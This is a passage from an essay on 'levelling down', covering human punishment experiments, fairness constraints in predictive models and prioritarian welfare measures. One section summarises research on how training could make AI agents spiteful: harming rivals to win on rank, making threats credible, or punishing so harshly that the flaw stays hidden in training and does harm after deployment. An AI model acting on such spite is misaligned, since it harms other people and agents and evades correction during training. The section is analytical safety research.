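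Suppose the other three can together spend 5 units to take 15 from the free-rider, who drops to 29. The group has lost 20 and nobody has gained, so if the game ends there, the fine is levelling down. But free-riding has earned less than contributing would have. If the free-rider contributes in later rounds, the group's total rises from 116 to 128 per round, and two such rounds more than make up for the 20 units lost. The other three each gain 8 per round and the former free-rider loses 12, so over the whole game the fine works more like a transfer than like levelling down.

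In general, a fine raises total welfare if:

*chance that the target changes course × later gain to the group > cost to the punisher + loss to the target*

A fine in Harvest destroyed 51 units of reward, so it was worth issuing only if it saved more than 51 apples on average. If everyone believes the threat of a fine, nobody has to carry it out, and that reward isn't lost.

Destroying an agent's gains can teach it to behave better only if it could have acted otherwise. The richer agent in Take apples merely started in the better room, so losing its apples could not teach it this. The target must also connect the fine with what it did. An agent that gets fined whenever it is ahead, however it got there, may learn only to avoid being ahead, and the easiest way to do that is to produce less. Finally, the target has to change course, because if it retaliates instead, both sides keep taking losses.

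### Fining free-riders

In experiments that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, cooperation flourished when players could punish one another at their own expense and broke down when they could not. Fehr and Gächter called this kind of punishment altruistic. Elster (2005) explains that the name fits because players in many such experiments know they will never meet the same partner again. If a punished free-rider later reforms, the free-rider's next partners can benefit but the punisher cannot.

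Fehr and Gächter thought that people punish free-riders out of anger. Angry punishment can still deter free-riding, even if the punisher doesn't intend it to. But people might also punish free-riders for being richer. Dawes, Fowler and colleagues point out in *Egalitarian motives in humans* that players who keep their money out of the pool end up with more than those who contribute. Fining the player with 44 therefore both enforces a norm and narrows the gap in earnings.

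One attempt to separate norm enforcement from a concern for equality made punishers pay as much as their targets lost, so that they couldn't catch up by punishing, but people still punished. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *The role of egalitarian motives in altruistic punishment*, accept this as evidence that people punish to enforce norms. It doesn't rule out a concern for equality, because reducing the richest player's payoff can still narrow the gaps between that player and the others.

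### Paying to burn money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, used a game in which no one could free-ride. They put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four and let them build up money by betting. The two players in each group whose surnames came first alphabetically received more to bet with, plus a gift, and everyone knew this. This left the favoured players with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Each player could then make one anonymous decision to destroy, or "burn", other players' money, but could not keep any of it. Burning cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

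Almost two thirds of players (62.5%) destroyed someone else's money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Deterrence cannot explain this, because the game was over and the favoured players owed their advantage to their surnames, not to anything they had done.

Fehr and Schmidt's envy term does not explain it well either. For the poorest player in a group of four, burning is worthwhile at 10 pence per pound if α is above about 0.43, and at 25 pence if α is above 3. In the population Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70% of people meet the first condition and only 10% meet the second, so far fewer of the poorest players should have burned at the higher price. But Zizzo and Oswald found no correlation between the price and whether people burned at all, though people burned smaller amounts at 25 pence.

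How the target had become rich seems to have mattered more. Disadvantaged players burned money that others had received as a gift much more heavily than money won by betting. This looks like anger at unfair treatment as much as dislike of the gap in wealth. The two are hard to separate here, though, because the richest players had nearly always been favoured.

Some of the burning was also pre-emptive. One favoured player wrote that the others were bound to attack, "So I fried them first". *Fear the evil eye* removes this motive by having everyone decide but carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so a player whose decisions count faces no attack from the others. Almost half the players still burned money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings. That figure is lower than in the first experiment partly because only one person, instead of three, could burn each player's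 money.

### Cutting incomes set by chance

Dawes and colleagues had a computer assign random incomes to 120 students, who played five rounds in groups of four and never met the same person twice. In each round, players saw everyone's income and could spend 1 unit to add 3 to another player's income or remove 3 from it. At least once, 68% of players cut somebody's income and 74% raised somebody's. Above-average earners received 71% of the cuts, and below-average earners received 62% of the gifts. The cuts did not decline as players gained experience, so confusion about the rules probably does not explain them.

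Unlike the agents in Take apples, which could only destroy, these students could have narrowed the gaps at the same cost by giving to whoever had least. Many gave, and many also levelled down.

The envy term again can't explain some of this. Suppose the poorest player spends 1 unit to take 3 from one of the three players ahead. The gap with that player shrinks by 2, but the gaps with the other two each grow by 1, so the total envy penalty stays the same. Since the poorest player also ends up 1 unit poorer, no value of α makes the cut worthwhile. Yet the lowest earner in each group spent 96% more on cuts than the highest earner. Perhaps people compare themselves mainly with whoever is at the top, or dislike inequality in the group as a whole, as an impartial planner might.

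Johnson and colleagues found some support for the second idea. They had the same people play a random-income game and a public goods game, and added random amounts to the payouts in the second so that the richest player was not always the free-rider. People who cut high incomes in the first game also tended to punish low contributors in the second. This link appeared when they measured incomes against the group's average, but not when they measured them against the punisher's own income. They conclude that a single disposition may lie behind both behaviours, in which case the taste for equality that wastes money in the first game also helps to sustain cooperation in the second.

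Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, doubts that people dislike inequality as such. In the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, each unit that a player gave away became three, so the group did best if everyone gave. Marczyk suggests that players may have punished the rich in advance because they expected them to be stingy. But in the main version that Johnson and colleagues ran, nobody could give anything, and 62% of people still cut others' incomes.

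Marczyk's own experiment is harder to rebut. He recruited 309 Americans online, gave them 100 points each, and told them what a fictitious other player had done. They could then deduct 30 points from that player without losing any of their own. When the other player had destroyed 20 of the participant's points, leaving the participant with 80 and the other player with 100, 63% deducted points. When the other player had instead collected an extra 20, leaving the participant with 100 and the other player with 120, only 18% did, although the participant was 20 points behind in both cases. A similar share (14% to 19%) deducted points when the extra 20 had not put the other player ahead.

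With a free deduction, 70% of Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population would have deducted in the second case. The stakes were tiny, since 20 points were worth 5 cents, and each observed percentage comes from about 35 people, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to large gaps. But inequality did matter when the other player had taken 20 points from the participant, as 75% punished a taker who ended up ahead and 39% punished one who was still behind. People seem to respond first to being harmed, and more strongly when the person who harmed them is also better off.

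### Children and the fifth eraser

In *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity* (Shaw and Olson, 2012), children aged six to eight decided what to do with a fifth eraser after two fictional children had each received two. Nobody had done anything wrong, yet most preferred to throw the fifth away rather than give it to one of the recipients. In a further experiment, the child deciding was also one of the two recipients, and children still tended to throw the spare eraser away.

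Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, repeated that last experiment with 120 Finnish children aged four to eight. Only 23% kept the extra eraser. Nylund (2020), in *Advantageous Inequity Aversion in 4–8-Year-Olds*, breaks the same results down by age: 58% of four-year-olds kept it, compared with only 4% of eight-year-olds. The children were not simply wasteful, since 79% handed out the spare erasers when there were two, one for each of two other children.

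If a child keeps the eraser, she has 3 erasers and the other child has 2, an outcome that Fehr and Schmidt's formula values at 3 − β for her. If she throws it away, both have 2, which the formula values at 2. Most of these children therefore acted as if β were above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible.

Deterrence plays no part here, but the children may have wanted to look fair in front of an adult. *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (Shaw, Montinari and colleagues, 2012) linked children's fair behaviour to whether the experimenter would know what they had chosen. According to Nylund, children in this line of research also gave themselves the better prize when they could make it look as though a fair procedure had produced that result. The erasers were also worth little, and Nylund cites a study in which children became less willing to throw things away as the items became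 more valuable, from erasers up to iPhones. Some of the Finnish children had not realised that they would get to keep the erasers.

Antfolk and colleagues tested whether children show such fairness to gain future favours. They asked each child to divide five erasers among themselves, a sibling, a friend and a stranger. If so, the children should have favoured the sibling and the friend over the stranger, but the results did not support this.

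### Learning someone else's dislike of inequality

Adults can pick up a similar preference from another person. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) had people respond to offers in the ultimatum game. They then responded on behalf of another person, called the Teacher, and learned after each decision whether the Teacher would have accepted or refused. For one group of 100, the Teacher usually refused only offers that gave the Teacher too little. For another group of 100, the Teacher also tended to refuse offers that gave the Teacher too much. Afterwards, everyone responded to offers for themselves again.

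The second group had become more likely to refuse unequal offers in their own favour. When the proposer kept 10 cents and offered them 90, their rejection rate rose by an estimated 0.12. The first group showed no such change, and neither group became more likely to refuse equal splits, so the second group had not simply become more likely to refuse any offer. Someone who refuses 90 cents because the proposer would get only 10 leaves both of them worse off, and there is no greedy proposer to deter.

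Zhang and colleagues compared several models of how the participants learned. The best one assumed that people estimated how strongly the Teacher disliked being behind and being ahead, rather than memorising the right answer to each offer. An inferred preference can carry over to situations the Teacher never faced. This matters for AI systems trained on human choices, because they could conceivably learn people's willingness to level down along with their sense of fairness.

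### Spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences. This definition includes a vengeful agent, which values harming wrongdoers even when this achieves nothing further, but excludes an agent that fines someone purely to change their behaviour.

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training might produce a spiteful agent:

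- Spite can make threats believable. If others expect an agent to accept heavy losses in order to hurt them, they may give in to its demands, so training could favour agents of this kind.
- Harming others can raise an agent's score directly. If the designer keeps whichever agent comes first, an agent can win by making its rivals do worse.
- An agent can learn spite from people, for example by imitating someone who retaliates even when it does them no good.
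- A useful tendency can generalise badly, as when someone takes revenge out of all proportion to what deterrence would require.

They do not mention inequity aversion, but an envy term seems to fit their definition, at least in its effects, because it rewards harming the leader whether or not the leader changes its behaviour. One could reply that the agent's objective is only to catch up, since it could also reduce its envy penalty by earning more itself. But when harming the leader is the easier way to reduce the penalty, the agent acts just as a spiteful one would until it is no longer behind.

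Envy can also make a threat believable. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who knows that the responder is envious enough to refuse a low offer will make a higher one, so the responder gets more without destroying anything. The responder does destroy gains when the proposer doesn't know about the envy and offers too little, or when the proposer cannot offer more.

Macé and colleagues do not want to remove punishment altogether, because an agent that never punishes is easy to exploit. But useful punishment is hard to tell from spite, and good behaviour during training may not reveal the difference. Suppose agents cooperate because each would punish the other for ever after a single betrayal. If nobody betrays anyone during training, the punishment never happens, so training cannot correct it for being too harsh. The first betrayal after deployment could then be very harmful.

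One remedy they propose is to select agents by their absolute performance instead of their rank. By the same reasoning, a designer who wants agents to deter overuse would do better to reward them for what the group later collects than for narrowing the gap with whoever is ahead.

### Telling deterrence from a taste for levelling down

Experimenters can separate these motives by changing the game so that each would lead to different behaviour. The table applies to an agent that understands the new rules and has only one of the three motives.

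| Change to the game | Deterrence | Envy | General spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target will never act again | Stops harming | Harms if behind | Harms |
| Chance alone decides who is ahead | Stops harming | Harms if behind | Harms |
| The greediest player is the poorest | Harms that player | Harms richer players | May harm anyone |
| The agent is already ahead | Harms if this changes conduct | Stops harming | Harms |

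A test for whether punishment serves a purpose must rule out the target's later interactions with anyone, not just with the punisher, because Elster's point about third parties implies that a fine may still benefit the target's next partners. Giving the target its advantage by luck can reveal envy but may miss vengeance, since a vengeful agent has no reason to harm somebody who was merely lucky. Vengeance would show if the agent punished a wrongdoer who will never act again.

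The amount of harm people choose to inflict also helps show their motive. Marczyk describes one experiment in which people could choose how much to deduct from someone who had taken their money, and the most common choice left the two equal. In another, people could pay a fixed fee to impose any amount of punishment, and the most common choice left the punisher ahead. Concern for equality alone would explain the first result but not the second.

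A trained agent's habit can be mistaken for envy or spite. An agent that learned to fine others in long games may keep doing so in the last round because it never had a reason to treat that round differently. To check for this, the experimenter can keep training the agent under the new rules and see whether it stops. If fining reduces what the agent collects and no longer changes anyone's behaviour, an agent rewarded only for what it or its group collects should eventually stop. An agent with a strong enough envy term in its reward still gains from every fine on someone ahead of it, so further training will not stop it from fining them.

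## Do fairness constraints on predictive models level down?

Designers often train predictive models, such as one that estimates a patient's chance of having cancer, under a group fairness constraint. The constraint requires some measure of the model's results to be the same for different groups, such as women and men. One way to meet it is to make the model worse for the group it serves better. This can happen even though a predictive model, unlike an envious agent, has no payoff of its own and so doesn't gain when somebody ahead of it loses.

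Designers can choose from many such measures. Demographic parity requires the model to give positive decisions to equal shares of each group. Equal opportunity requires equal recall, which is the share of true cases that the model finds. Equalised odds requires equal recall and equal false-alarm rates. These rules require the rates to be equal across groups but don't set how high or low they should be, so a model that gives nobody a positive decision satisfies all three.

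### Equal recall in cancer screening

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) discuss cancer screening in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Suppose a model decides which patients to send for further tests, and 1,000 people in each of two groups have cancer. The model finds 800 cancers in the first group and 700 in the second. A hospital could equalise recall by finding 100 more cancers in the second group or by missing 100 more in the first.

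Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why training tends to produce a result between levelling up and levelling down. Designers usually ask for the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint, and changing the decisions based on the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups contain such decisions, so training tends to change some in each.

For example, suppose the model flags everyone whose chance of cancer is above 50%, which gives the most correct decisions. Suppose also that each group has 100 patients at each risk level of 25%, 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and so on. If the model stops flagging the patients at 55%, it misses 55 cancers but clears 45 healthy people, so it makes only 10 fewer correct decisions. If it starts flagging the patients at 45%, it finds 45 more cancers but wrongly flags 55 healthy people, which is again 10 fewer correct decisions. Changing the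 decision for patients whose risk is further from 50% loses more correct decisions.

| Way to close the gap | Recall, first group | Recall, second group | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gap | 80% | 70% | 0 |
| Raise the second group | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| Lower the first group | 70% | 70% | about 31 |
| Change both | 74.5% | 74.5% | 20 |

The most accurate model with equal recall misses 55 more cancers in the first group and finds 45 more in the second. Lowering recall in the first group reduces accuracy much less than raising it by the same amount in the second, because patients above the 50% line are more likely to have cancer than patients below it, so removing a flag changes recall more than adding one.

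The relative size of the groups also matters. If the second group were a tenth of the size, raising its recall would require changing far fewer decisions. The most accurate model with equal recall would find 78% of cancers in both groups, a loss of only 2 percentage points for the larger group. This is somewhat reassuring because the badly served group is often a small minority.

Accuracy is a poor objective here because it treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary test. A hospital that cared more about missed cancers would set the threshold well below 50%, and recall would be higher in both groups. But an equal-recall rule would still lower recall in the first group, because reclassifying patients just above and just below the new threshold would still worsen results the least by the hospital's own objective.

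Most of the outcomes in the table are not levelling down in the strict sense. When the model changes decisions in both groups, the second group gains. Even when it only lowers the first group's recall, 45 or more healthy people in that group avoid an unnecessary test. This levels down recall, but it levels down welfare only if we compare the groups' averages and think the missed cancers matter more than the avoided tests.

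### Does this happen in practice?

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two widely used toolkits for building fair models, Fairlearn (which began at Microsoft) and AI Fairness 360 (from IBM). In these runs, the better-off group lost performance and the worse-off group gained some. Mittelstadt and colleagues leave open whether this counts as true levelling down. It doesn't on the definition used so far, because the worse-off group gains. An egalitarian or a prioritarian could defend it as a transfer if that gain is large enough.

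Image classifiers provide a clearer case. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of fairness methods on models that had to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They compared each method with the same kind of model trained without it, treating men and women as the two groups. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both groups, usually more for the group that had started with higher accuracy. All but one also lowered recall, even though most of this research measures fairness by the gap in recall.

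This is worse than ordinary levelling down, because the people at the bottom lose too. It resembles Parfit's later case, in which everyone goes completely blind.

Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to the size of modern image models. A small model makes many mistakes even on the examples it learned from, so a designer can shift those mistakes from one group to another. A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly. With hardly any mistakes on either group, it already satisfies an equal-recall rule on those images, and the rule gives it nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where it comes down to how well the network generalises to each group:

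*expected gap ≈ |extra error on new images, group 1 − extra error on new images, group 2|*

A method that uses no new images has no direct way to improve the network's accuracy for the worse-off group. But it can easily make the network less accurate overall, for example by adding noise to training or stopping it early. Errors then rise for both groups, and the gap often shrinks. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in several of the methods, though they did not isolate the cause in each one.

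Their own remedy was to generate extra, varied training images. With 10,000 real images and results averaged over 32 attributes, this raised overall accuracy from 89.41% to 89.58% and accuracy for the worse-off group from 85.68% to 85.91%, but it also widened the gap in recall from 23.18 to 24.65 points. A researcher who judged the method by that gap would have rejected it, although it was more accurate for both groups. But the gains are small, and in their main comparison the method lowered recall, which would be a serious drawback in cancer screening.

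They also found a real trade-off. When they divided people into four groups by gender and whether they had the attribute in question, and concentrated the extra images on whichever group was doing worst, that group's accuracy rose from 61.74% to 68.06%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%. Because the worst-served group gained, the overall loss is not evidence of levelling down.

Many studies of fairness methods report only overall accuracy and the size of the gap between groups. If accuracy falls and the gap narrows, the better-off group may have lost while the other gained, or both groups may have lost. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group. They advise against using its recall alone, because a model can get perfect recall by flagging everyone.

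### What is wrong with parity at a lower level?

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down partly because people directly lose benefits such as an earlier diagnosis. They also argue that it can harm relations between people by stigmatising a group, weakening solidarity or showing unequal concern. When Jackson, Mississippi, closed public swimming pools in the 1960s rather than let Black and white residents swim together, it deprived everyone of the pools and insulted Black residents in particular.

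Something similar could happen with a screening model. Suppose the hospital finds that it misses 30% of the second group's cancers, and responds by raising the first group's miss rate to 30%. It has treated the second group's complaint as if it were about a statistic rather than missed cancers. The hospital still misses that group's cancers as often as before, and patients in the first group may blame them for the change. The hospital has also passed up a chance to improve the second group's care, which is what Mittelstadt and colleagues mean by a missed opportunity for substantive equality.

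They concede that levelling down can have indirect benefits, for instance when it removes an entrenched and unjust advantage. But they argue that fairness researchers rarely measure and report what is needed to show that such benefits exist. That seems right, and the benefits are much more plausible when people are competing, as they are for jobs, than in cancer diagnosis, where missing one person's cancer doesn't improve anyone else's chances of surviving theirs.

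A defender of parity might reply that the gap is wrong because somebody built the model that produced it. On this deontic reading, parity is a requirement on how a hospital treats its patients, and it doesn't imply that equality makes the world better. This is more plausible than the claim that unequal recall is bad in itself. But if the hospital owes this duty to the worse-served patients, the duty supports only levelling up. A patient in the second group can reasonably demand that the hospital look for her cancer as carefully as for other people's, but not that it look less carefully for theirs.

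One could instead drop parity as the standard and say that algorithmic discrimination is bad when, and because, it harms people. The hospital then has a reason to reduce the 300 missed cancers in the second group, and no reason to add to the 200 in the first. But it is difficult to decide what counts as harm. The second group may be much better off with the model than with no screening, in which case it has been harmed only compared with a better model the hospital could have used.

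### Is this Goodhart's law?

Mittelstadt and colleagues connect levelling down with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A gap in recall is often a sign that the designers had too little data about one group or gave it too little attention. If they train the model to remove the gap, it can disappear without any improvement in the data or the attention.

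But this describes a failure only if the gap was a proxy for something else. Someone who thinks unequal recall is itself unjust gets what they wanted when both groups have 70% recall. Their measure still matches their aim, so any objection to them has to be moral. Whether parity illustrates Goodhart's law therefore depends on whether the designer valued equality itself or used it as a proxy for helping the worse-off group. Parfit raised the same question about egalitarians in general.

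The image classifiers fit Goodhart's law in a slightly different way. Most of the methods never measured the gap on new images, so training could hardly have exploited it. If anyone was targeting the gap, it was the researchers, who kept and published the methods that reduced it.

### A benchmark that counts harm

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared thirteen methods on seven image datasets. They started by carefully tuning an ordinary model for each dataset, with no fairness method at all. A method then met their no-harm rule if it did at least as well as this baseline for every group:

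*error for group g under the new model ≤ error for group g under the baseline, for every g*

Adding up their test results gives 90 combinations of method and dataset, since one method could not handle one of the datasets.

| Result compared with the baseline | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both groups gain | 29 |
| Worse-off group gains, better-off group loses | 9 |
| Both groups lose | 39 |
| Worse-off group loses, better-off group gains | 13 |

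The trade-off people usually have in mind, in which the better-off group loses and the other gains, was the rarest result. Both groups lost in 39 cases, more than four times as often. Not all of these cases are levelling down, because sometimes the gap also grew. Still, Tan and colleagues had chosen each model's settings to avoid harm where possible, so a designer who considered only the gap would probably have caused more harm.

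Two methods show how misleading the gap can be. GapReg adds a penalty for differences between groups to the training objective. RandAugment has no fairness aim and simply distorts the training images at random, so that the model sees more variety. The table gives their accuracy on CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair. (The better-off group's figure is the worse-off group's plus the gap.)

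| Training method | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.76% | 90.52% | 6.76 |
| GapReg | 83.17% | 89.07% | 5.90 |
| RandAugment | 83.89% | 90.69% | 6.80 |

GapReg has the smallest gap and the worst results for both groups, while RandAugment has the largest gap and the best results for both. RandAugment's gains are tiny here, but the pattern also appears on other datasets. Tan and colleagues found that RandAugment was better for both groups on all seven datasets, though the gap grew on five of them. GapReg made both groups worse off on five of the seven.

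Using a larger model can also help the worse-off group while widening the gap. Tan and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.2, an older Meta model that handles images and text. Across their datasets, average accuracy for the worse-off group was 70.5% with the larger version and 69.3% with the smaller one, but the average gap was 11.1 points with the larger version and 10.1 with the smaller. A strict enough penalty for gaps would favour the smaller version.

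A method that passes a no-harm rule on one set of data may not pass it on another. One method, which retrains only the last layer of a network, passed on all seven datasets when Tan and colleagues chose its settings. On new test images, it was better for both groups on only two of the seven.

### Searching only efficient models

A designer can limit the search to Pareto-efficient models instead of checking for harm afterwards. A model is Pareto efficient if no other available model does better for one group without doing worse for another. Lees, Balashankar and Subramanian (2019), in *What is Fair?*, proposed an early version of this approach, which looks for the efficient model closest to equal performance.

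In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained models to predict whether people in three samples of US census survey data were employed, and gradually increased an ordinary penalty for unfairness. In all three samples, the penalty led to clearly inefficient models, meaning that some other model would have done better for men or for women without doing worse for the other group.

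Their alternative has two levels. The inner level trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the groups' losses (a loss is a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are):

*weight 1 × loss of group 1 + weight 2 × loss of group 2*

The outer level adjusts the two weights to make the resulting model as fair as possible by the designer's chosen measure. That measure can influence the model only through the weights. If both weights are positive, the inner level can never choose a model that could be improved for one group without making it worse for the other, because the improved model would have a lower weighted sum.

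If we apply this method to the outcomes introduced at the beginning, using welfare instead of losses, it can never select B (4, 4), because A (10, 4) is better under any positive weights. It can select either A or C (8, 6), and a designer who wants a smaller gap will get C. The measure of inequality still affects the result, but only by selecting among outcomes where nobody has been made worse off without benefit to someone else.

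Tanji and colleagues prove the guarantee only for fairly simple models, and it applies to the losses that the training minimises. A large image network makes almost no errors on its training images whatever the weights, so efficiency on those images is weak evidence of efficiency on new ones. The designer would have to measure the groups' losses on images held back from training. Efficiency also does not rule out lopsided trades, so if the designer cares only about the gap between the groups, the method might make one group much worse off in return for a negligible gain for the other.

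In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) use "Pareto optimal" in a different sense, to describe the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's own goals and a fairness score. If the decision-maker is a bank, a rule is optimal when no other rule both serves the bank's goals better and scores better on fairness. Loan applicants count only through the fairness score, so if that score measures a gap, an optimal rule can still level down.

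Wilms and Heitz prove that some of these optimal rules prefer people who are less likely to succeed. Suppose the bank must have the same repayment rate among approved borrowers in two groups. Approved borrowers in one group repay 70% of the time. The other group has 50 approved applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 70% chance, which makes 80% overall. If the bank turns away the 50 safest applicants, the rates match. Those applicants lose their loans and nobody else gets one. (If there were enough riskier applicants to approve instead, that might cost the bank less.)

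Changing the software would not necessarily help. The best trade-offs depend on the population, the bank's goals and the fairness score. Wilms and Heitz show that these trade-offs are the same whether engineers adjust the data, the training or the final decisions. The bank would need a different fairness score, or a rule that protects applicants directly.

### Holding the total fixed

A designer can sometimes rule out levelling down by fixing the total amount to distribute. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports simulations of online advertising in which parity between groups left users worse off until the total number of impressions (times users saw an advertisement) was held fixed.

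Fixing the number of times a platform must show an advertisement can help prevent levelling down. Suppose a platform shows a job advertisement to 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. It can reach parity by showing the advertisement to 40 of each, but then 20 men lose an opportunity and no woman gains one. If it has to show the advertisement 100 times, the only equal split is 50 and 50, so every impression taken from a man goes to a woman. Do and Usunier argue similarly about recommender systems.

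But fixing a total preserves only the quantity being counted. If the platform shows a job ad to ten women who have no interest in the job instead of ten men who wanted it, the number of impressions stays the same but users as a whole are worse off. Many benefits of prediction also have no natural total to fix. A hospital could require its model to flag a fixed number of patients, but the number of cancers found would still depend on which patients it flagged.

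### What a no-harm rule costs

A no-harm rule forbids much more than levelling down. Starting from A, it rules out both the move to B and the transfer to C, whereas restricting the search to efficient models would allow the transfer. The no-harm rule blocks the transfer because it forbids any loss to the first person, however much someone else would gain.

This matters most when the groups compete for something scarce. Suppose a hospital can afford only 1,000 follow-up tests, and its current model sends 700 of them to the first group because past doctors took that group's symptoms more seriously. Any model that gives more tests to the second group must give fewer to the first, and may then find fewer of the first group's cancers. If it does, the no-harm rule would reject it even if it found more cancers in total, because the hospital would be measuring harm against a model that reflects the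 past neglect of the second group.

The concession by Mittelstadt and colleagues about unjust advantages therefore counts against an unconditional no-harm rule. It counts much less for recognising eyeglasses, or for screening with no shortage of tests, because one group's accurate results don't harm the other, and having a scan read correctly isn't in itself an unjust advantage.

The choice of baseline is also somewhat arbitrary. Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and its learning rate can noticeably change how well a model serves each group. Two competent engineers could therefore start with different baselines and protect different levels of performance. A careless engineer would find the rule easier to satisfy, since almost any new model does better than a badly trained one. Tan and colleagues tune the baseline thoroughly, which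 makes it harder for a weak model to satisfy the rule but doesn't show that either group was entitled to its baseline performance.

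## Does giving priority to the worse-off avoid levelling down?

Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, so their view gives a hospital a strong reason to find cancers in badly off patients. Unlike a parity rule, it does not depend on the gap between groups, so it gives the hospital no reason to miss cancers in anyone else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prioritarian score of an outcome as a sum with one term for each person:

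*score = f(first person's welfare) + f(second person's welfare) + …*

The function f has to be strictly increasing, so that more welfare always adds to the score, and strictly concave, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The square root meets both conditions. Raising someone from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the score, while raising someone from 9 to 10 adds 0.16.

If one person loses welfare and everyone else stays the same, that person's term falls and the other terms don't change, so the score falls. This holds for any outcome and any number of people. A designer can therefore give as much priority to the worse-off as they like without reaching a threshold, like the one for a gap penalty, above which levelling down can raise the score. If each term is the square root of a person's welfare, A (10, 4) scores 5.16, B (4, 4) scores 4 and C (8, 6) scores 5.28. The planner prefers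 to make the transfer that turns A into C, and if it can't, it has a reason to keep A rather than move to B.

Parfit thinks prioritarians also escape his objection to the weaker claim that levelling down is good in one respect. They don't believe inequality is bad in itself, so they can deny that its disappearance is in any way an improvement.

### Nash welfare and generalised means

Researchers in reinforcement learning often use prioritarian scores under other names. *FairDICE* (2025), for example, adds up a strictly concave function of each party's expected return. If the function is the logarithm, maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising Nash welfare, the geometric mean of everyone's welfare.

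Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use a broader family of scores called generalised means:

*generalised mean = (average of welfare^p)^(1/p)*

When p is 1, this is the plain average. When p is 1/2, it ranks outcomes as the sum of square roots does. As p approaches 0, it becomes Nash welfare. As p falls further, it gives increasing priority to the worse-off, until in the limit only the worst-off person counts.

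| Value of p | A (10, 4) | B (4, 4) | C (8, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 1/2 (square roots) | 6.66 | 4 | 6.96 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 6.32 | 4 | 6.93 |
| −1 | 5.71 | 4 | 6.86 |

Each figure is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the outcome. B scores 4 in every row because everyone in B has 4. A always scores more because one person in A has more than 4 and nobody has less. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) lists this property, monotonicity, among those that characterise the family. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) likewise gives Pareto efficiency as its first reason for choosing Nash welfare.

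The guarantee depends on everyone's welfare being positive. If one person has 0, the product is always 0, so (10, 0) and (4, 0) get the same Nash score even though the first person is 6 better off in one of them. If one person's welfare is negative, maximising the product can favour levelling down, since (10, −1) scores −10 and (4, −1) scores −4. This could easily happen in games where agents fine one another. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all rewards are positive. Another solution is to add a constant to every return before multiplying, but the constant must be large enough to make even the worst possible return positive.

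As Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, rescaling one person's rewards doesn't change which option has the highest Nash welfare, so a designer need not put everyone's rewards on a common scale. Suppose we record the second person's welfare in units a tenth the size, which turns A into (10, 40). The second person now looks better off than the first, but Nash welfare still ranks all the options as before. It counts a doubling of welfare equally whoever receives it. That is sensible if we can't compare different agents' rewards, but a prioritarian who thinks we can may prefer a function such as the square root.

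### How much may a planner take from the better-off?

A score that never favours levelling down can still favour redistribution that takes far more welfare from the better-off than it gives to the worse-off. For example, it could favour raising one person's welfare from 4 to 5 even if that meant taking a much larger amount from someone who has 10,000.

| Score | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|
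| Plain sum | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | about 47 |
| Nash welfare | 2,000 |
| Generalised mean with p = −1 | about 9,980 |

With square roots, the planner would accept destroying 46 units to move one. Many people will find that excessive, and the bottom row even more so. But these trades aren't levelling down, because somebody gains. Someone who dislikes them can choose a function that still gives priority to the worse-off, but less of it.

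Designers may also want to limit trades in the other direction, where one person loses so that another can gain a great deal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes such a limit for AI systems that aim to preserve people's power, meaning roughly their ability to achieve a range of possible goals. Certain reductions in one person's power should not be offset by any increase, however large, in the power of someone who started with equal power. Square roots don't impose this limit, because dropping one person from 4 to 1 lowers the score by 1, and raising another from 4 to 9 makes up for it. If f is −1 divided by welfare, which gives the same ranking as p = −1, the same drop lowers the score by 0.75, and no gain for another person at 4 can add more than 0.25.

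*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter with trained agents. In Clean Up, the method and settings with the highest total return gave 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. Those with the highest Nash welfare gave 1,353 apples, about 4% fewer, but the agents shared them far more evenly, with a Nash welfare of 270.

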